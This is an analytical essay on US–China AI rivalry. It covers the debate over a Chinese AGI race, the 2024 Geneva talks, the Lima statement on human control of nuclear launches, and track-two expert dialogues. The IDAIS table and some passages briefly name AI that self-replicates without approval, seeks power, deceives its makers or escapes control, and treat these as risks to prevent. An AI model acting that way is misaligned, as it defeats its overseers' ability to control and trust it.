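Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, has made the best-known case against the belief. In a 2026 book chapter, "The most dangerous fiction", he argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote this passage in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and largely agree. They see no secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race and, at least in public, no Chinese attempt to win. They add that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chips. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes at length a similar argument that the real race to AGI is mostly between US-based companies.

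Werner argues that the fiction that China is racing to build AGI first is dangerous because it could become self-fulfilling. American companies aim their warnings at Washington, but Chinese leaders hear them too. If those leaders conclude that falling behind in AI means permanent subjection, they can either try much harder to catch up or try to stop everyone, for instance by disrupting chip production in Taiwan. Either response would look to Americans like proof that the warnings were correct.

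But the companies' interests don't make the claim false. Some of the criticism is also less independent than it looks, because the Transformer article is by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors and draws on their joint paper. The historian Niall Ferguson, who has no evident stake in the companies' lobbying, describes two "barely controlled" races in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers.

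A stronger objection is that capabilities matter whatever anyone intends. A government can change its goals much faster than it can build data centres or train engineers. In August 2024 Werner put China about a year behind, and the Lowy Institute, which is sceptical about decisive advantage, also thinks the gap is not years long. A lead of that size can reverse. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, argues that a small lead could grow very quickly once AI systems do most AI research. If so, whoever is ahead at that moment gains the advantage, and an American planner can't safely ignore a close rival, even one currently focused on factories.

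This objection depends on how much the winner would gain. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even AGI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, because the rival could use decoys and move its weapons unpredictably, and the attacker could never rehearse the attack in the real world. A well-prepared nuclear state would keep its independence even if it lost the race. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe a technology can do, so a false belief in decisive advantage may be as dangerous as a true one.

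Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, but reach the opposite conclusion from the commission's. If that premise is true and states care most about survival, China has strong reasons to sabotage or attack an American project before it succeeds. Racing would also tempt the leading country to take risks with a system it might not be able to control. A government should therefore fear the race more the more strongly it believes that superintelligence would be decisive. This is a good argument against racing towards superintelligence, but it leaves open what the United States should do if China races anyway.

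In *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024), Kerry McInerney, also at Cambridge, argues that talk of an AI arms race draws on old racial images of China as technologically powerful but morally alien, and on the idea that China and the United States are civilisations bound to clash. This could help explain why weak evidence convinces Americans that China is racing to build AGI first, but it isn't evidence for or against that claim. Race also isn't necessary for such fears, since Americans spoke in similar terms about Soviet missiles in the late 1950s.

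### An arms race or a security dilemma

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the American defence analyst Paul Scharre objects to the term "arms race". He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, under which rivals' military spending grows abnormally fast because of their rivalry. Military spending normally grows 4 to 5% a year, but in an arms race the rate exceeds 10% and may reach 25%. In 2020 the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research, or 0.7% of its budget, and most private investment in AI doesn't go into weapons.

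These figures are old. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's AI request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or roughly 31% a year. Wallace's threshold is far lower, but it applies to military spending as a whole, not to AI alone. The 2021 request is also less than a fifth of the 2020 estimate, which shows how hard it is to decide what counts as AI spending.

Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes the situation better. Suppose one army automates some of its decisions to react faster. Its rival then has to automate too to keep up, and both end up with less control over a war. This can happen even if neither side spends abnormally or wants a war. A government that thinks it is in an arms race looks for ways to win it, while one that sees a security dilemma has reason to look for limits both sides would accept.

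Scharre, like China's planners, compares AI to electricity. By his figures, China's share of world manufacturing fell from about a third in 1790 to 6% in 1900 because Europe industrialised first, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land. A country that spreads a general-purpose technology through its economy faster than its rivals can become much more powerful without trying to build a superweapon. Some Americans may therefore be right to worry about AI Plus, though not for the reason they usually give.

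He also warns that belief in a race can by itself make armies skimp on testing. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under pressure to meet its schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so even in this example the pressure to hurry was domestic.

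### The missile gap

The closest precedent is the missile gap of 1957–61. Sputnik led Americans to believe that the Soviet Union had, or soon would have, many more intercontinental missiles than the United States, because a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead to New York. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

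| Intercontinental missiles | Number |
|---|---|
| American estimate of August 1958 for possible Soviet strength in 1960 | 100 |
| The same estimate for 1961 or 1962 | 500 |
| American estimate of September 1961 for current Soviet strength | 10–25 launchers |
| Soviet missiles actually ready in 1961 | About 4 |
| American land-based missiles by 1967 | 1,054 |

The United States also had 656 missiles on submarines by 1967. In a speech in San Francisco that September, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara explained why the build-up had continued after Washington knew there was no missile gap. He said that in 1961 the Soviet Union had very few missiles but could have built many more. There was no evidence that it planned to, but American planners had to allow for the possibility. He thought the United States would not have needed such a large force if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

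McNamara was describing the argument from capabilities and the harm it did. He also said that the Soviet build-up of the mid-1960s was partly a reaction to the American one. By 1970 the Soviet Union had more land-based missiles than the United States. People who had warned of a Soviet lead could say they had only been early, though by McNamara's account American missiles had helped cause that lead. The Soviet Union would presumably have built a large force anyway, so American policy probably affected its timing and size more than its existence.

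The belief that China is racing to build AGI is harder to check than the missile gap was, because satellite photos of launch sites could disprove the gap but can't reveal a government's goals. Khrushchev also exaggerated Soviet strength, while Beijing plays down any wish to win an AI race. Unlike the supposed Soviet missiles, DeepSeek's model was real. Americans overestimated Soviet missile capabilities, but many underestimated China's AI capabilities and may still be wrong about its aims.

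### Have American programmes changed Chinese goals?

When Altman made his claim in 2017, it was apparently false. By November 2024, it was at best unclear whether the Chinese government was racing to build AGI, but the belief was partly true of Chinese companies. Biden's officials seem to have acted on the belief in making policy, while some of Trump's advisers talked about a race without believing that AGI was near. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. To David Sacks, another adviser, winning meant having the world run on American technology.

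The timing undermines most of the evidence that American talk has changed Chinese aims. The Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, called for attention to AGI in April 2023, a year and a half before the commission's report. DeepSeek's founder was also talking about AGI that year. Both came soon after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that an American product influenced them more than any American programme or speech about China did.

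Wu's speech on superintelligence and the line in the five-year plan came after the commission's report, so they could be reactions to it. But by then DeepSeek had shown Chinese companies and officials how much they could do, and Alibaba, like OpenAI, had investors to impress. No known Chinese document gives the American programme as the reason for a new goal.

The most direct testimony comes from Samm Sacks, who was in Shanghai for a conference when the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan opens by declaring that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Sacks recalls a Chinese participant saying that the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single secondhand remark, and it doesn't show that Beijing changed any policy. But it describes an early stage of the process that Werner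 fears, in which hawks gain influence and cautious people lose it. That kind of shift would come before a change of goals.

Several other writers make stronger claims. He and Heeks reviewed the literature on an "AI cold war" and found critics who blame that narrative for self-reinforcing militarisation. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, warns that the framing's accuracy matters less than its power to come true, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. These are warnings about what could happen, and the known record doesn't yet show that American racing created a Chinese goal.

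American AI companies would probably have raced to build AGI even without China, because they compete with each other for customers, staff and investment. But the belief that China is racing has given them an argument that persuades policymakers in Washington, and they have used it against rules that might have slowed all of them down at once.

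## The 2024 talks in Geneva and the Lima statement on nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI and reached no agreement. On 16 November, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons. The two governments distrusted each other both times, so mistrust alone can't explain why only the Lima meeting produced an agreement.

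### Two agendas for Geneva

American officials briefed reporters a few days before the Geneva meeting. According to Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024), they wanted to exchange first thoughts on technical risks, mainly from advanced systems, and to compare what each country was doing at home. They expected no joint statement and ruled out both technical collaboration and negotiation over American "technology protection policies", which include the chip controls. BusinessLIVE's *US, China to discuss AI risks* (2024) reported that one official said China's rapid use of AI in civilian, military and security work often undermined the security of the United States and its allies. The talks would let Washington raise this concern directly.

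Beijing announced a broader agenda. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) listed the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", and presented the list as agreed by both sides. The last item was broad enough to include chips. Beijing also had its own reason to talk about global governance. Geopolitechs reports that some analysts worry a bilateral arrangement with Washington would make it harder for China to speak for developing countries.

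So the Americans had publicly refused to negotiate over the subject Beijing cared about most. Their motive was reasonable, because a government that accepts safety promises in exchange for chips gives its rival a reason to hold back on safety until it gets the chips. But the refusal also made it likely that the Chinese would use some of the meeting to complain.

Other American decisions can't have improved the mood in Geneva. Earlier in May, Reuters had reported plans to restrict China's access to the most advanced American AI models. The Diplomat noted that on the day of the meeting, Biden announced steep tariff increases on Chinese goods and quadrupled the duty on electric vehicles, though the tariffs had little to do with AI safety.

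### What each government published

Both governments published short readouts. The main points below come from the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) and from CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), which the Chinese government posted on its English website.

| | American readout | Chinese readout |
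|---|---|---|
| Description of the talks | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
| What AI should be | "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" | "Beneficial, safe and fair" |
| International rules | Build global consensus on safe AI | The United Nations as the main channel |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and repression" |
| Left out | China's complaint, the United Nations | The American complaint |
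| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the leaders agreed in San Francisco |

Each government reported its own complaint and left out the other's. The White House text did not mention China's complaint about chips, and the official Chinese account did not mention Washington's accusation that China was misusing AI.

Neither text names a specific danger that both sides recognised. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) admits that the meeting produced no significant results but writes that the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work. As Biden's former national security adviser, he has an interest in defending the meeting. If he is right, both governments chose not to publish what was probably the meeting's most useful outcome.

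The Chinese complaint sounds harsher in English than it needs to. CGTN's wording is a "solemn position" on American "repression", while Geopolitechs' *China's readout* translates the same passage as a "stern stance" on American "pressure". "Solemn position" is a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy, so its use doesn't show that anyone at the talks was unusually angry.

### How each side read the other

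Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology and national security at the White House, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American team. American officials had expected the Chinese team to have two leaders as well, one from the Foreign Ministry and one from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. The Chinese readout lists only one Chinese chair, Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania. Neither readout explains the difference, and the Americans may have misunderstood the plan.

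Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, gives the harshest American account. He writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the United States sent leading technical experts to outline the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. He concludes that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get technology and catch up. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) also describe a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials, and they blame it for the talks' turn to politics and trade.

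The two delegation lists only partly support this account. The Chinese team included officials from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the planning agency and the Cyberspace Administration, which together regulate and promote most Chinese AI. Chhabra and Center held policy posts themselves, and neither government published the names of the other people it sent. The teams may have differed mainly in who led them and what instructions they had. A technical official from the industry ministry could have attended the whole meeting and said very little.

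A complaint about chips is not enough evidence for McGuire's conclusion about Chinese motives. The Chinese government would have complained whether it sincerely feared losing control of AI or wanted only the technology, because the chip controls were hurting its companies. A refusal to discuss risks, or an offer of safety promises in exchange for chips, would have been more revealing. McGuire doesn't report either, and according to both readouts the two sides did discuss risks.

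Chinese commentators were just as quick to see bad faith. In Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), Li Haidong of the China Foreign Affairs University accused Washington of turning AI into a weapon to preserve its lead and suppress China's development. Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences cited the American briefing before the talks and the reported plans to restrict models, and concluded that Washington's hardliners would not change their attitude. The newspaper also ran a commentary titled *US needs to abandon hypocrisy in AI cooperation with China* (2024). Global Times is state-owned and could be expected to take this line, but the American measures it cited were real.

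The distrust was self-fulfilling to a small degree. Washington restricted chips partly because it distrusted Beijing. Chinese officials complained about the restrictions in Geneva, and some Americans then took the complaint as proof that Beijing wasn't serious about safety. The American refusal to discuss chips also confirmed what many Chinese already thought about American talk of safety. But the conflict over chips was real and older than the talks, and it would probably have come up even if each side had believed everything the other said about AI risk.

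### Why there was no second round

In May 2024, Geopolitechs' *A few thoughts* inferred from the last lines of both readouts that a second round was likely. Two weeks after the Geneva talks, *Keeping the genie bottled*, by two Chinese scholars (Sun and Zhang 2024), called for a regular dialogue. The next official session took place more than two years later, under a different US president.

Mistrust was part of the reason. Many American officials were unhappy with the meeting, and in November 2024 the United States hosted a new network of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco without inviting China. But China's exclusion has a more ordinary explanation, because China did not unveil its rough equivalent of such an institute until February 2025.

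Poor preparation was at least as important. Ryan Hass, who ran an earlier state visit by Xi from the American side, called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). In his view, the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and the meeting's goals, which diplomats normally settle in advance. As a result, there was no agreed list of work for a second round to continue.

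Nobody was clearly in charge of a follow-up, either. In 2026, Asia Society found a split between expertise and authority in both governments that probably existed in 2024 too. Chhabra and Center would have needed a Chinese counterpart who could commit the industry ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, which a Foreign Ministry department head could not do.

A week after the Geneva meeting, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that a Trump administration might suspend the AI talks. Trump won the election in November, and for more than a year his administration showed little interest in reviving them.

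These causes probably mattered at different times. The lack of an agreed agenda fits the summer of 2024 better than the election or mistrust does. The election can't explain that summer, because Biden's officials were still in office and negotiating with China over the sentence on nuclear weapons. Mistrust doesn't explain it well either, since it didn't stop those negotiations. From January 2025, the change of president was probably enough to keep the channel closed. When the two governments agreed to resume in May 2026, they hardly trusted each other more than before. R. David Edelman of MIT, who takes part in unofficial talks with Chinese experts, told Hass that such dialogue rests on mutual interest, not mutual trust.

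It is also not unusual for a dialogue between these countries to stop after one meeting. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls that China suspended talks on military affairs, law enforcement and climate change after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. When the American defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart about a spy balloon in 2023, the Chinese army did not put the call through.

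### Two resolutions at the United Nations

At the United Nations, meanwhile, each government co-sponsored a resolution on AI that the other had proposed. The General Assembly adopted the American resolution, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, in March 2024, and the Chinese one, on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity, in July.

Neither resolution is binding, and both are limited to civilian AI, so this support committed neither government to much. Washington got Beijing's endorsement of the phrase that American officials would repeat in Geneva two months later, and Beijing got Washington's endorsement of a larger role for the United Nations in helping poorer countries. Suspicion didn't stop either government from signing a text its rival had drafted, though the resolutions aren't evidence that the two trusted each other.

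### The sentence from Lima

According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two leaders in Lima "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the official Chinese summary included the same point about nuclear weapons. Both governments therefore publicly reported the same result, which they had not done after Geneva.

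The United States had already made this commitment on its own in 2022, in a Pentagon review of nuclear policy. In June 2023, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*, Sullivan suggested that the nuclear powers require "a human in the loop for command, control and deployment". There were rumours of a pledge before the Woodside summit that November, but the leaders didn't make one. Biden's aides said Sullivan would keep discussing the matter with Wang Yi, China's top diplomat. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* described the lack of a pledge as unsurprising, because the two countries seemed to have had few direct conversations about military AI.

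Washington then applied some public pressure in May 2024, when Paul Dean, a State Department official, said it "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation" (Asia Financial's *US asks China to declare AI will never control its nuclear arms*). But when reporters asked before Geneva whether the talks would prioritize nuclear weapons, American officials would not commit.

China hesitated for more than a year. Sullivan says this was because Chinese officials are generally sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and because Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so an agreement with Washington would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow.

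The hesitation also fits China's wider attitude to nuclear talks. Liang and Kuramitsu (2024), in *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*, describe three American proposals from November 2023, on notice of missile launches, a crisis hotline and avoiding clashes in space. By May 2024, China had given no substantive reply and had declined another meeting. The Pentagon estimated that China had 500 operational warheads and would have 1,000 by 2030. A country expanding its arsenal like this has good reason to be wary of talks that might lead to limits. According to McGuire, leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and think the Soviet Union weakened itself by making concessions.

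It isn't publicly known why the hesitation ended. At a briefing in Lima, a reporter reminded Sullivan that China had recently refused to join a declaration in Seoul against using AI in nuclear launches, and asked what had changed. Sullivan said he couldn't speak for Chinese decision-making, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). He added only, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

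The wording may have made it easier for China to agree. Sullivan's 2023 suggestion covered command, control and deployment, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China could accept it without promising anything about its early-warning radars or the systems that pass on orders. In Lima, Xi was also making a joint statement with another president rather than signing a text that many governments had negotiated. The meeting was Biden's last with Xi as president, so it was the last chance to agree on anything with his administration. Experts from both countries had also been discussing the subject unofficially for years. All of these explanations fit the timing, and there is no evidence yet to choose between them.

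### Was the statement cheap?

The obvious objection is that Biden and Xi promised not to do something neither of them wanted to do. One person quoted in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) thought "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" on keeping AI away from nuclear weapons. Sullivan nearly conceded this in Lima when he said there was no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI.

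The promise is also impossible to check. Satellites can count missile silos, but an inspector checking whether software could launch a missile would need access to either country's most secret systems, and engineers could change the software the day after the inspection.

The statement is therefore a weak signal of intentions. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 50% chance that China is a security seeker, and that a security seeker would have a 95% chance of agreeing to such a statement and a hostile state a 90% chance. After Lima, the official should raise the estimate that China is a security seeker to about 51%.

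The long delay suggests that agreeing to the sentence had some drawbacks for China, which could otherwise have agreed to it at Woodside. By Sullivan's account, these drawbacks were diplomatic, such as friction with Russia. Accepting them showed that China valued a result with Washington, but not that it would hold back in a race for military AI.

MacCarthy and Schonander accept most of the objection but still think Lima is a good model. By their account, the two governments negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, but each had its own reasons for the policy. Neither side's restraint depended on the other's, so it mattered less that nobody could verify it. This argument is persuasive for nuclear launch decisions, but it limits what we can learn from Lima about harder cases. If both governments prefer human control whatever the other does, they aren't in an assurance game, and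 their agreement doesn't show that they could cooperate in one.

McGuire makes a similar point when he calls nuclear weapons "likely a class of one". He thinks no other military use of AI has advantages that both countries would willingly give up. Leaving decisions to a machine helps a commander a lot when air defences react in seconds, but it helps a president very little with a nuclear launch.

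The Lima sentence leaves out a good deal even within nuclear policy. Suppose an AI system misreads radar data as incoming missiles and warns a president that eight minutes remain to respond. If the president orders a launch, a human has made the decision, as the sentence requires, but it was based on the system's error. Some readers have also taken the sentence to cover more than it does. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) cites Lima as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must not replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a launch, although the agreed words don't cover carrying one out.

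In Lima, Sullivan presented the statement as a foundation for further work. He described a long-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. His argument has some merit. If Chinese planners came to believe that the United States was automating its launch decisions, they might feel pressure to automate their own to avoid losing their missiles before anyone could respond. A public statement by both presidents makes that belief slightly less likely, and it gives officials an agreed phrase to quote if they suspect that the other side has changed its policy.

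The record since then supports only part of this defence. The Lima statement showed that the two governments could agree on wording about military AI, which was not obvious after Geneva. Kimmel polled seven former American officials with experience of talks with China, who rated twelve possible topics for an AI dialogue. They gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress, and one was nuclear risk. The sample is tiny and came from Kimmel's own contacts, and the officials may have rated nuclear risk highly just because Lima had already happened.

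The statement has done less as a foundation for further agreements. Sullivan admitted at the time that Biden's team had no assurance Trump would build on it, and no further official agreement on AI followed for a year and a half. After the Shenzhen summit of November 2026, Bessent described a looser understanding on military AI. It sounds like an extension of Lima, but neither government put it into a written statement.

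As a more convincing next step, each government could explain to the other where people are involved in its launch procedure and which warnings they receive from machines. Both would be reluctant, because the explanation would reveal something about how to disrupt the procedure. That risk would also make the explanation much better evidence of intentions than the Lima statement.

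## Unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese experts

A group of American and Chinese experts privately agreed that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons before Biden and Xi agreed to the same thing in Lima. Organisers of track-two talks hope for this kind of sequence, in which experts learn what the other side fears and tell officials at home, who then stop reading every precaution as a threat. In the assurance game, one observer raced because he did not know that his own country frightened anyone, and a good dialogue should correct that sort of mistake. The organisers' explanation of how this should work is much stronger than their evidence that it does.

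### How organisers expect a dialogue to change minds

Organisers usually invite people who know officials well but no longer speak for them, such as former ministers, retired generals and scientists who advise the government. They try to bring back the same people each time, because few participants will admit a weakness in their own country's plans to a stranger.

Many organisers of these dialogues use the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. A retired general can then say that his army tests its software badly without being named in the press. Governments benefit too. R. David Edelman of MIT, who takes part in such talks, told Brookings that officials can pick up an idea from them or deny any connection with it.

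The participants then have to agree on what their words mean. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes a series that met in Thailand at about the same time as the official talks in Geneva. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said the two sides had talked past each other about autonomous weapons. The Chinese might say "platform" where the Americans said "system", and they understood the difference only after both sides had written down their definitions.

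The participants then work through a scenario. In one of this group's exercises, a faulty algorithm causes a weapon from "Green-Land" to hit an aircraft from "Blue-Land", killing the pilot. The participants quickly saw that nobody in Blue-Land would believe it was an accident. To prove that it was, Green-Land would need safety standards and technical records prepared beforehand. According to a former senior American official, this was an eye-opener for the Chinese participants, who had preferred to discuss general principles. The group then drafted standards for testing such weapons and investigating accidents.

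Participants also report privately to their governments. The Americans met Pentagon officials before they flew to Thailand and planned to meet them again on their return. The former official described briefing old colleagues over a beer and hoped that the Chinese did something similar.

A public statement comes last, if at all. It gives officials wording that experts from both countries have already accepted, and it shows whether the participants will repeat in public what they said in private.

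Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, writes that Western officials tend to think rules and openness gradually produce trust, while Chinese officials more often want trust before they cooperate. If she is right, when an American proposes a joint exercise to build trust, his Chinese counterpart may want that trust before agreeing to it. Track-two talks can avoid this problem because they require very little trust to begin with.

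### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The best-documented series began in July 2019, when people from Brookings approached Fu Ying at a conference in Beijing. Fu is a former vice-minister who chairs Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), and they asked her whether the two institutions could hold talks on AI and national security. Chris Meserole, then at Brookings, later explained the American motive in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Talk of an arms race was growing in both capitals, he said, and the two countries had hardly any way to discuss it. He also thought rules on nuclear weapons had started between two powers and spread from there.

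The first round took place in Beijing that October, the second in Munich in February 2020 and the third online. The teams kept everything confidential until December 2020, when *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) described four topics: targets that AI weapons should never attack, human oversight, limits on training data, and international rules. The Chinese team had proposed grading weapons on five levels from semi-automated to fully automated. Both teams affirmed that AI weapons must comply with international law and stay under appropriate human oversight. John Allen, a retired general who was then president of Brookings, found more agreement than disagreement among the experts.

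Meserole thinks the most useful early documents were memos in which each side described how it thought AI systems fail. If American officers believe that Chinese engineers don't know about these failures, they will expect China to deploy weapons quickly and without much testing, which gives them a reason to skip tests themselves. A competent Chinese memo removes that reason. Meserole says the memos helped to rebut people who wanted to rush AI into military systems, but he doesn't name a programme that slowed down as a result.

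The teams also wrote glossaries. At the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, they compared how each government defined six terms, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. They deliberately didn't look for a common definition. The American experts published Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) that August and have since added ten terms, while the Chinese experts published their own lists. The two sides together proposed 20 terms on AI risk and then each defined nine, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

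The result is two glossaries side by side, though supporters sometimes call it a shared glossary. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher who worked on the Chinese one, sees this as an advantage. China Daily reported that she told a Brookings webinar in January 2025 that comparing definitions helps to "map out where our risk perceptions actually diverge". For example, CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) divides weapons into offensive and defensive, while the American entry does not. The difference matters in a security dilemma, where each side calls its own weapons defensive.

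Some of the glossary's American definitions would surprise people who work on AI safety. A risk is catastrophic if the event would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population (about 68 million people for the United States), or immediately make half of its infrastructure or habitable environment unusable. The threshold for an "existential" risk is 20% of the world's population, whereas AI researchers usually reserve the word for human extinction or something close to it. Two experts could easily agree to "prevent existential risks" with very different events in mind.

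The definition of "meaningful human control" requires more than the sentence from Lima. It requires people to make informed decisions about using a weapon, know enough about the target and the situation to judge whether the attack is lawful, and be trained on a properly tested weapon. A president who orders a nuclear launch because of a false radar warning would satisfy the Lima sentence, but probably not this definition.

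Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed many of the scenarios. She began with simple hypotheticals, then moved to games in which Americans and Chinese played on the same team. She wrote the accidents so that either country could have caused them. The two sides also took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider learned a lot from how the dangers they chose differed.

Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* turned some of this work into a model of a military crisis with four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. Suppose an AI system watching a strait mistakes fishing boats for landing craft. Drones fire on the boats, one sinks, and the other country sends warships. Those warships also carry AI systems, which can fail and start the cycle again. Sisson wants the two governments to decide which of these failures to address first, but she admits that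 nobody can estimate how likely any of them is. She suggests ranking them by the number of foreseeable scenarios or by how soon the technology will be ready for use.

The replies show what experts from the two teams can say in public. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who leads the American team, points out that an inspector can't easily tell military software from civilian software, or a drone with AI from one without it. He suggests that the two countries exchange their principles for testing but not their code, and promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua warns that in many weapons supposedly under human control, the person merely approves what the machine has chosen. His criticism applies to both armies, and a Chinese official would be unlikely to make it at a track-one meeting.

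The talks also gave the Americans first-hand evidence about whether China is racing to build AGI. Ryan Hass of Brookings noticed that his Chinese colleagues were more sceptical about AGI than the Americans. Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies doubted that the current approach would lead to AGI, though Xiao said that Chinese experts disagree fiercely about this. But the Chinese participants in these talks are mostly security scholars. An American who heard only them would get the wrong impression of Alibaba or DeepSeek, whose leaders have said that they want to build AGI.

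By February 2026 the dialogue had reached its fourteenth round, attended by more than 40 people in Munich. The topics included loss of control, ways of grading AI risks and misuse by non-state groups (CISS, 2026). The agenda had therefore moved in six years from weapons towards the dangers of frontier AI.

### Did the talks lead to Lima?

Kahl said in January 2025 that the dialogue had produced agreement on human control of nuclear launches, among other points, and that he was proud the two presidents had endorsed it. The dialogue could have had some influence, since Brookings published the experts' agreement before the Geneva meeting, at least six months before Lima. But the Pentagon had already adopted the principle in 2022, so the dialogue can't explain the American position. It might have helped on the Chinese side, where officials hesitated for more than a year. Showing that it did would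 require confirmation from a Chinese official, or a memo from Tsinghua that reached the people who decided.

A participant in the Thailand series similarly said that without track two, AI probably would not have been among the main results of the Woodside summit, because officials needed to feel comfortable with the subject before recommending it to their leaders. That may be partly true, but Biden and Xi would very likely have discussed AI anyway, since ChatGPT had come out a year earlier and both governments had signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England two weeks before the summit.

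### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together more computer scientists than security experts and aim to produce public statements. The participants come from several countries, but the best-known are from China and North America. According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, Andrew Yao signed the first three statements and Geoffrey Hinton signed the second and third.

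| Meeting | Well-known participants | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Yao, Yoshua Bengio | Registration of powerful models, independent audits, a third of AI research spending for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Yao, Bengio, Hinton | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without approval, seeks power, deceives its makers, or helps with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks |
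| Venice, September 2024 | Yao, Bengio, Hinton | Emergency preparedness, proof of safety from developers, research on independent verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Yao, Hinton | Red lines, research on AI that is safe by design |

The statements have become more practical in some respects. After setting red lines for AI systems in Beijing, the scientists discussed in Venice who would check that they were respected. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called on states to encourage AI safety institutes, prepare for emergencies and fund research into verification. Developers would have to show their own governments that a model won't cross the red lines. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* adds that states could make access to their markets depend on meeting global standards. This is a sensible way to enforce a rule, but a Chinese official who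 has spent years dealing with export controls might well see it as one more restriction.

The Shanghai meeting took place just before the city's World AI Conference, where a Chinese adviser who had briefed the Politburo warned that AI could get out of control by improving itself. *Special Edition*, an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China, reports that Hinton also held private meetings about AI safety around the conference. This is better access than most track-two groups get. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* listed no later dialogue as of March 2026.

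The statements show that eminent scientists in both countries are willing to endorse strict limits on AI. They don't show that the meetings changed anyone's mind, because Bengio, Hinton and Yao were publicly worried about AI before they signed. Neither government has adopted the red lines. The statements may still do some good in Washington, where officials sometimes hear that no serious scientist in China cares about these risks.

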